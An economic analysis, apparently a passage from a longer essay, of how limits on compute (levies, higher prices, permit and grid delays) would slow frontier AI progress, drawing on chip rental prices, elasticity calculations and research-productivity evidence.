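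Researchers and compute are complements, and labs hire the number of researchers that suits their compute, so they would lose a lot with far fewer researchers but gain less with far more. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61, equal weights and fixed compute, cutting labour to a tenth reduces research effort to about a fifth, while multiplying it by ten raises effort only 2.1-fold. The thought experiment therefore shows that labour matters now, which few people dispute, but not how much additional labour would help.

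AI labour also runs on compute, so a shortage of chips limits how much of it a lab can use, even if that labour is an excellent substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a statement by OpenAI in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI could have run experiments on those chips but evidently thought coding inference was worth more, so its researchers' time was scarce enough to justify giving up some experiments.

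Some evidence suggests that the returns to AI labour fall quickly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Returns to human contributors' work fell more slowly.

### Better judgement as a way to save experiments

More capable researchers can also save compute by choosing better experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this directly. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single H100. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same and used the best expert attempt on each problem as the standard.

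A model's multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed to reach the same score. A model that needs 10 hours where the expert needs 20 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before.

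This is good evidence that judgement can replace compute, at least in small experiments. But the models' final scores relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration, so the models were improving much more slowly at finding better answers than at reaching a good one quickly. None of the 540 submissions contained a component that was new to the literature, though the human submissions contained none either. The best human researchers were also more careful than the models to check whether an improvement was just random variation.

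The tasks also favoured quick experiments that needed little compute and had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the multipliers of the two models they tried roughly halved, although four problems are too few to be sure of the drop. Experiments on a single H100 cannot establish whether a method works at frontier scale, so TasteVal provides little evidence about the near-frontier experiments that account for the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If good judgement reduces the number of small experiments a lab needs, the large ones that remain could become the bottleneck.

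A lab can save computing time on experiments by making a model think longer between them, but the extra thinking uses some of the compute saved. Longer thinking made an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, about 1.4 times as efficient, though the range for that estimate includes no improvement. It also raised the total cost of each run by 53 per cent.

### What researchers say limits them

In a survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, respondents cited talent more often than compute as a limit on their work. Few AI researchers train frontier models, so their answers are weak evidence about what limits frontier labs.

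More recent surveys have mostly asked how much AI speeds up people's work. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 put their productivity gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's staff put theirs at about four times with Claude Mythos Preview, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. Both figures suggest that labs have much more effective labour than their headcounts indicate, but neither shows whether a shortage of chips is limiting what that extra labour can do.

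Accounts from inside the labs differ. An OpenAI researcher stressed data after GPT-4.5, while the emphasis in leaked DeepSeek minutes was on compute. A better survey would ask research managers at every lab the three questions that Cunningham and colleagues propose: how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either one, the two would be complements. The managers' guesses might be wrong, but they have relevant experience because they decide which experiments to cancel.

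### A range for the effect of compute

If the growth rate of a lab's compute halved for several years, for example from ninefold to threefold a year, progress would slow by 50 per cent under the proportional rule of Whitfill and colleagues. If better methods needed no compute, the same change would slow progress by 27 per cent, because it would affect only the 54 per cent of progress that comes directly from training compute. If AI has also doubled the overall pace of progress since those estimates were made, training compute now accounts for about 27 per cent of progress, and the slowdown would be about 14 per cent.

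A slowdown of about 15 to 50 per cent is therefore defensible, with 25 to 45 per cent more likely than the extremes. The low end is hard to believe as a long-run figure because it assumes that experiments and AI researchers need no additional chips. The slowdown could exceed 50 per cent if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen experiment continues at larger scales.

Estimates vary widely, mainly because compute, staff and data have grown together at every lab, so no one can tell from past growth what would happen if only one slowed. Estimates of algorithmic progress are also uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues' figure of 3.5-fold a year has a 95 per cent range from about 2-fold to 37-fold. Tadepalli compared published estimates of how many times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and their central values ranged from about 0.8 to 4. Labs know how much compute they use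 for experiments but have published almost no yearly figures.

A one-off cut in compute delays progress much less than permanently slower compute growth. If a lab had 20 per cent less compute than planned but its compute kept growing at the same rate, its models' horizons would eventually be about 18 per cent shorter under the proportional rule, or about 10 per cent shorter if only training compute mattered. That is a delay of one to two months if horizons double every seven months, or two to four weeks at the recent pace of doubling every 3.6 months.

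## What a higher cost of compute would do

A lab that loses 20 per cent of its compute falls a few weeks or months behind. A 20 per cent rise in the cost of compute would not necessarily have the same effect, because the lab might pay more and keep using as many chips, or the companies that own the chips might absorb the cost. A tax on compute is the simplest case to work through.

### Who pays a levy on compute

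Suppose there are 100 chips for rent, no more can arrive this year, and at $3 an hour renters want exactly 100. The government then imposes a levy of 20 per cent on the rent. If owners try to pass it on by charging $3.60, renters want fewer than 100 chips and some sit idle. An idle chip earns nothing, so its owner offers it for less and the other owners have to follow. The price falls until renters want all 100 chips again, which happens at $3 including the levy. Owners keep $2.50 of that and the government collects 50 cents. Renters pay the same price for the same chips, so the levy does not change how much compute anyone uses.

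If owners can buy fewer chips when renting them out becomes less profitable, some of the levy falls on renters. How much depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which sellers offer more compute when the price they keep rises by one per cent. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage by which buyers want less when the price they pay rises by one per cent. (A lab that spends a fixed budget on compute has a demand elasticity of 1.) With a levy at rate t:

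compute with the levy ÷ compute without it = (1 + t)^(−εη/(ε + η))

The derivation is short:

1. Sellers offer a quantity proportional to S^ε, where S is the price they keep. Buyers want a quantity proportional to B^(−η), where B is the price they pay. The levy makes B equal to (1 + t) × S.
2. The two quantities must be equal, so S^(ε+η) is proportional to (1 + t)^(−η). The levy therefore multiplies the price that sellers keep by (1 + t)^(−η/(ε+η)).
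3. Raising that factor to the power ε gives the change in quantity.

If the supply of compute would otherwise triple every year, any shortfall can also be expressed as a delay. The table gives the results for a 20 per cent levy, a starting rent of $3 and a demand elasticity of 1.

| Elasticity of supply | Buyers pay | Sellers keep | Change in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed supply) | $3.00 | $2.50 | None | None |
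| 1 | $3.29 | $2.74 | −9% | 1 month |
| Unlimited | $3.60 | $3.00 | −17% | 2 months |

These are one-off losses. With both elasticities at 1, the world has 9 per cent less compute this year and every later year, but compute still triples annually and stays one month behind. Slower growth is much more serious. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, it would be 17 per cent lower after one year, the same as in the table's last row. But five years' growth would then take six years, and the delay would keep growing. A levy could slow growth this much only if its rate kept rising. Even with unlimited supply, the rate would have to rise from 20 per cent in the first year to 44 per cent in the second and about 150 per cent by the fifth.

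The calculation assumes that prices move until supply matches demand, but chip rents do not always adjust this way. Cloud companies usually set a fixed price for on-demand chips and change it rarely, so when demand jumps they run out of chips instead of charging more. During such a shortage, they could add the levy to the bill and still rent out every chip. Buyers would pay the levy, but the number of chips rented would again stay the same.

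### How supply has responded to high rents

The next table shows how the rent for an H100 has changed since 2023. Latent Space's *$2 H100s* and Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Bullwhip*, describe the rush of 2023 and what came after. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) gives prices for one-year contracts, based on a monthly survey of more than 100 companies in the market. The September figure comes from Ornn, a trading platform for computing power, as reported by 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

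| Date | Rent for an H100, per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | About $4.70 | Early market rate |
| 2023 peak | $8 to over $9 | Market and on-demand rates |
| 2024 | About $2 | Market rate |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| September 2026 | $3.28 | Hourly cloud rental |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals |
| October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |

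Advertised and actual rents in the same week of October differed by more than the levy in the example, so small differences between rows mean little. The large swings are real, though, and suggest that supply barely responds to price within a few months. Rent on one-year contracts rose 38 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. By then every kind of on-demand chip had sold out, and customers had booked all the capacity due to open before late summer. By Ornn's figures, the rent for a B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose from $6.75 in early September to almost $10 in early November. If owners could have found more chips within weeks, rents would probably have stopped rising much sooner.

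Over a year or two, the supply of compute responds considerably to higher prices. When an H100 rented for $4.70 an hour, its owner could recover its cost in under 18 months, according to Latent Space, and investors put far more money into chips. The chips took time to deliver, so rents stayed high for most of 2023, then fell to about $2 an hour as they arrived.

According to Tunguz, a venture capitalist, the shortage has since moved from part to part. GPUs were scarce in 2023, memory and flash storage in 2024 and 2025, ordinary processors in late 2025 and hard disks in 2026. Each shortage left the makers of the next component with too few orders, and they needed years to catch up. The supply of one part can therefore respond strongly to its price while a shortage of another still limits how many data centres can open.

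Memory has had the most extreme price increases. The technology blogger Martin Alderson found that the price of DDR5, a common type of computer memory, rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. SemiAnalysis estimated that DDR5 contract prices in early 2026 were about five times what they were a year earlier. AI chips use a different type, high-bandwidth memory, but factories make both from the same silicon wafers, so a shortage of one affects the other. Alderson says new memory factories will not open in large numbers until 2028, and he thinks that until then some data centres will be unable to run, however much their owners spend.

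The jump in memory prices also provides some of the only direct evidence that a higher cost reduced the amount of compute. Companies that assemble AI servers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. That lowered the expected return on new data centres, and SemiAnalysis reports that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects as a result. This probably reduced total compute by less than it seems, since other companies could use the memory that these companies didn't buy. Rents for compute also soon rose enough to make many such projects worthwhile again.

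### Which sellers could absorb the cost

Nvidia could afford to absorb a levy. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making its products, was 76 per cent in the quarter to January 2024, up from 63 per cent a year earlier. At that margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs about $7,200 to make. If a 20 per cent levy on chip sales left buyers paying the same total, Nvidia would receive $25,000 per chip and still have a strong incentive to sell as many as TSMC could produce.

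The cloud companies that rent out the chips can absorb much less of the cost. SemiAnalysis estimates that their large contracts with AI labs typically return between 13 and 19 per cent a year. For example, a cluster that costs $100 million, brings in $35 million a year for five years and costs $5 million a year to run would return about 15 per cent a year. If the cloud company bore the whole of a 20 per cent levy on rents, its annual revenue would fall to $29 million and its return to about 7 per cent, which may be less than it pays to borrow. It would then stop building unless the cluster cost about $19 million less. Nvidia and the memory makers could afford to cut their prices by that much, and while they can sell only a fixed number of chips, they would earn more by cutting prices than by leaving some unsold.

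That adjustment would take time. Cloud companies that have already bought their chips cannot get a refund from Nvidia, and those that have signed five-year contracts at a fixed rent may be unable to pass the levy on to the lab. Some could go bankrupt even if total compute hardly changed, though their chips would presumably keep running under new owners.

### How much buyers cut back

There seems to be no published estimate of the elasticity of demand for AI compute, and past prices are a poor guide because demand was growing so fast. The best evidence that demand is inelastic is what buyers have paid to avoid waiting. In early 2026 some customers of Amazon's cloud were bidding $14 an hour for B200s, which belong to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Around the same time, according to another post by Tunguz (2026), the usual rent for Blackwell chips was $4.08 an hour, up from $2.75 two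 months before. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that some companies were paying more than the current rate to reserve chips for later. Anthropic and Google have both rented from SpaceX at well above the usual price. Buyers who will pay double for a chip today are unlikely to give it up over a 20 per cent levy.

Price rises about as large as the example levy have also happened overnight. Scott (2026) reported in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* that the chip-rental company Nebius raised its on-demand rates by 17 to 21 per cent on 1 October 2026. CoreWeave had raised its prices by 20 per cent in the spring and lengthened its minimum contract from one year to three. Neither company would have done so if it had expected to lose many customers, and market rents for B200s kept rising for more than five weeks after Nebius's increase. But both companies were responding to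 strong demand, and a levy imposed in a weak market would meet more resistance.

SemiAnalysis argues that businesses get five to ten times as much value from AI tools as they pay for them, so chip rents could rise a long way before demand fell. It calls demand "relatively inelastic (for now)". The estimate comes largely from the firm's own experience and that of other heavy users. SemiAnalysis also arranges chip rentals, so it has some financial interest in strong demand. An average return is also weak evidence about the least valuable uses, which buyers would drop first.

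The prices that labs charge for tokens also give an indication of how elastic demand is. Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged in 2026, even as chip rents rose, because OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war and cheap open models had improved. Use of AI surged, but growth in spending slowed sharply. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving the price raises use by about 40 per cent and cuts spending by about 30 per cent, whereas at 1.5 use nearly triples and spending rises by about 40 per cent. The slowdown in spending growth fits an elasticity nearer to or below 1, though use was also growing for reasons unrelated to price.

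Price affects which model customers choose more than whether they use AI at all. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, told Phillips that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the most, and that a fairly cheap model could now do much of the work. If a levy made frontier models more expensive, some customers would switch to smaller models that need less compute. This would reduce both total demand for compute and the revenue that frontier labs use to pay for research.

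The delay from a 20 per cent levy depends on these uncertain elasticities, so it is useful to compare the delay across a range of values, again assuming that compute would otherwise triple each year.

| | Demand elasticity 0.5 | Demand elasticity 1 | Demand elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply elasticity 0.3 | 0.4 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months |
| Supply elasticity 1 | 0.7 months | 1.0 month | 1.3 months |
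| Supply elasticity 3 | 0.9 months | 1.5 months | 2.4 months |

For the first year after a levy, the top row seems to fit the evidence from rents best, though even that row may overstate the effect while memory is in short supply. After several years, supply probably responds about as much as in the lower rows. With a demand elasticity between 0.5 and 1, the delay would then be three to six weeks.

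### Whether frontier labs could outbid everyone else

A levy on all compute might affect frontier labs even less than it affects the average buyer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. With Anthropic and xAI included, the share was 20 to 30 per cent, and the labs inside Google and Meta used roughly another 15 per cent. The rest went to smaller developers, open models, image and video generators, scientific work and the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

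Suppose the five labs use 40 per cent of the world's compute and a levy reduces the total by 9 per cent. If the labs refuse to give up any chips, everyone else has to manage with about 15 per cent less. Some of these users could not afford to compete, but others would be hard to outbid. Meta, for example, earns most of its revenue from advertising and would not readily give up the chips it uses to select advertisements.

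Chip owners could avoid a levy on frontier labs alone by renting to other customers. Suppose the world's supply of compute is completely fixed, the labs use 40 per cent of it and every buyer has a demand elasticity of 1. A 20 per cent levy on the labs would then reduce their compute by about 11 per cent, or five weeks of growth, whereas the same levy on all buyers would not reduce it at all. If the labs used 80 per cent of the supply, the reduction would be only 4 per cent, because there would be few other customers to take the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic could reach that share within five years if they keep growing faster than the rest of the world.

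The leading labs cannot keep increasing their share of AI compute indefinitely. By Epoch AI's figures, spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, about 3 per cent of American GDP. If the labs' share stopped growing, the industry would have to more than double this spending every year for their compute to keep quadrupling. AI's share of memory production cannot rise indefinitely either. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites a forecast that AI will use most of the world's memory production in 2026 and 69 per cent in 2027, which leaves less to take from makers of phones and laptops.

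### Measures that raise the price

Many policies besides a tax on chips would raise the cost of AI. Higher electricity tariffs are the most obvious, but electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. xAI's Colossus data centre needed about 300 megawatts for some 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts each. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, each chip's electricity costs 12 cents an hour, about 5 per cent of the $2.35 rent on an H100 in March 2026. An estimate based on construction costs gives a similar share. A gigawatt of AI capacity can cost as much as $50 billion to build, or $10 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Running it constantly would use about $700 million of electricity a year, 6 or 7 per cent of the combined annual cost.

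Doubling the electricity price would therefore have a similar effect to a levy of about 6 per cent. With both elasticities at 1, it would reduce the amount of compute by about 3 per cent and delay its growth by roughly ten days. A large rise in electricity prices could matter a great deal to households near a data centre but make little difference to the labs that use it.

Payments for copyright licences affect a lab's budget more than its choice of how many chips to rent, because they don't change the price of another chip. If Anthropic had to pay publishers $2 billion a year, the bill would equal about 5 per cent of its spending on compute at the late-2026 rate. A lab with money to spare would still rent every chip worth its price, but one that was already spending all its money would have to rent fewer. A court order barring a lab from using certain data would be more serious, though it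 would limit data rather than compute.

Liability for harm done by AI systems would mostly fall on products that people use. It would make each chip that serves customers less profitable, so a lab might serve fewer customers. This could free chips for research, at least at first, so liability could reduce the use of AI without slowing the development of new models. Over time, the lab would have less revenue to rent research chips. If courts also held labs liable for accidents during development, research would become more expensive too.

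### Measures that withhold compute or time

Restrictions on permits, grid connections or chips limit the supply of compute even when buyers would pay almost anything. *Bubble or Boom?* (Sterling, 2026) reports that AI hardware was sitting in warehouses in autumn 2026 because there wasn't enough electricity to run it. The owners had already paid for the hardware, so a lack of money was not what stopped them from using it.

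When supply triples every year, opening every new data centre six months late would leave the world with 42 per cent less compute at any given date than it would otherwise have had. A levy would have to be 200 per cent to cause the same reduction if both elasticities were 1, or 73 per cent if supply were unlimited at a constant price. Delaying all new capacity by just one month would have the same effect as the 20 per cent levy in the earlier example. In practice, permit and grid delays do not affect every project, and companies can partly avoid them by building elsewhere.

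Withholding compute benefits different people than a levy does. If the supply fell by 42 per cent and the elasticity of demand were 1, rents would rise by 73 per cent, and the owners of existing chips would collect the increase. With a levy, the government collects the money. Restrictions on one group of buyers can also help another. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, suggests that the American rule of November 2026 against renting chips to Chinese companies may leave more chips for OpenAI and Anthropic.

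In 2025, Epoch AI argued that delays would lengthen as labs grew, because each new scale of investment requires building something that takes longer.

| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
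| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

On these figures, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors would be unwilling to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, since a wrong guess would be ruinous. They would more likely pay for a tenfold expansion and see whether it was profitable before deciding on the next. Longer lead times would delay each of these decisions. Epoch AI calculated that a lab on OpenAI's course would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if past growth continued, but around 2035 with the longer lead times. This slowdown in growth would last, unlike the effect of a levy at a constant rate.

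So far OpenAI has grown faster than that forecast assumed. The essay assumed that OpenAI's compute spending was growing 2.2-fold a year, but Brockman later testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026, triple the amount in 2025. A determined company can also shorten lead times. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a project of that size would normally take up to two years. But OpenAI's own plans show some signs of the predicted slowdown. If "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027 means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity would be growing 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold.

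Governments could add to these lead times. Epoch AI notes that federal environmental reviews in the United States took an average of four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, longer than the expected construction time of TSMC's factory in Arizona. Companies can save some of that time by starting the permit process before they have the money. Phillips reported that opposition to AI-related construction had become an issue in the American elections of November 2026. If it leads to fewer permits, that opposition could slow the growth of compute more than any likely increase in electricity tariffs would.

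### When a levy would do more than this

The argument that a levy would have little effect is strongest during a shortage, when sellers make large profits and factories are already running at full capacity. But those profits also fund new supply. A levy that falls entirely on sellers this year makes new chip factories and data centres less attractive investments, and the resulting loss of compute appears two or three years later, so a study of the first year alone would miss it.

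The size of the delayed effect depends on how profitable the market is when investors decide whether to buy. At a rent of $4.70, a 20 per cent levy borne by the owner would have lengthened the time needed to recover the cost of an H100 from about 18 months to under two years, and most investors would still have bought it. At $2, the same levy would have lengthened it from about three and a half years to more than four, ignoring running costs. Many owners expect to replace their chips after three to five years, so some would not have bought them.

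Late 2026 may be closer to the second case than the shortage earlier in the year would suggest. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips in November. SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. That is roughly what its largest customers pay, according to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, so the premium small renters had been paying for scarcity had almost disappeared. Ornn's price for the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, had fallen 16 per cent from its peak two weeks earlier, according to SpaceX资讯's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (2026).

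Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Even a leading lab gives up chips when it expects to have something cheaper or better. But the decline has not reached every part of the market. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports Elon Musk as saying that deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. As the seller, Musk has an interest in customers believing this, but it makes sense because large training runs need connected clusters and most other work does not.

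Investors could also withdraw altogether. Phillips reported that AI shares sold off sharply in 2026 and borrowing costs were rising, while labs were paying more for chips and charging less for tokens. The large cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on data centres and chips, so they could not easily replace investors' money with their own. Nervous lenders might stop lending because of a levy, in which case far more than 17 per cent of planned compute could disappear. There is little sign of this yet. By Sterling's figures, four of the largest American technology companies still planned to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, even after Chinese AI shares had collapsed. A levy of a few per cent probably would not stop them either, though investors could still lose confidence suddenly.

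Weaker labs would suffer before the leaders, and some would have to shrink or close. Anthropic was spending 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in late 2026, and a 20 per cent levy passed on in full would raise that to about 70 cents. A lab that already spends more on compute than it earns would have to ask its investors to cover the increase. The leaders also tend to hold contracts of four or five years, while smaller labs more often rent for one to three years and would face the higher price sooner.

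Their chips would then become available to the leaders, who might end up with as much compute as before. The leaders would also have fewer competitors to copy from and less reason to hurry.
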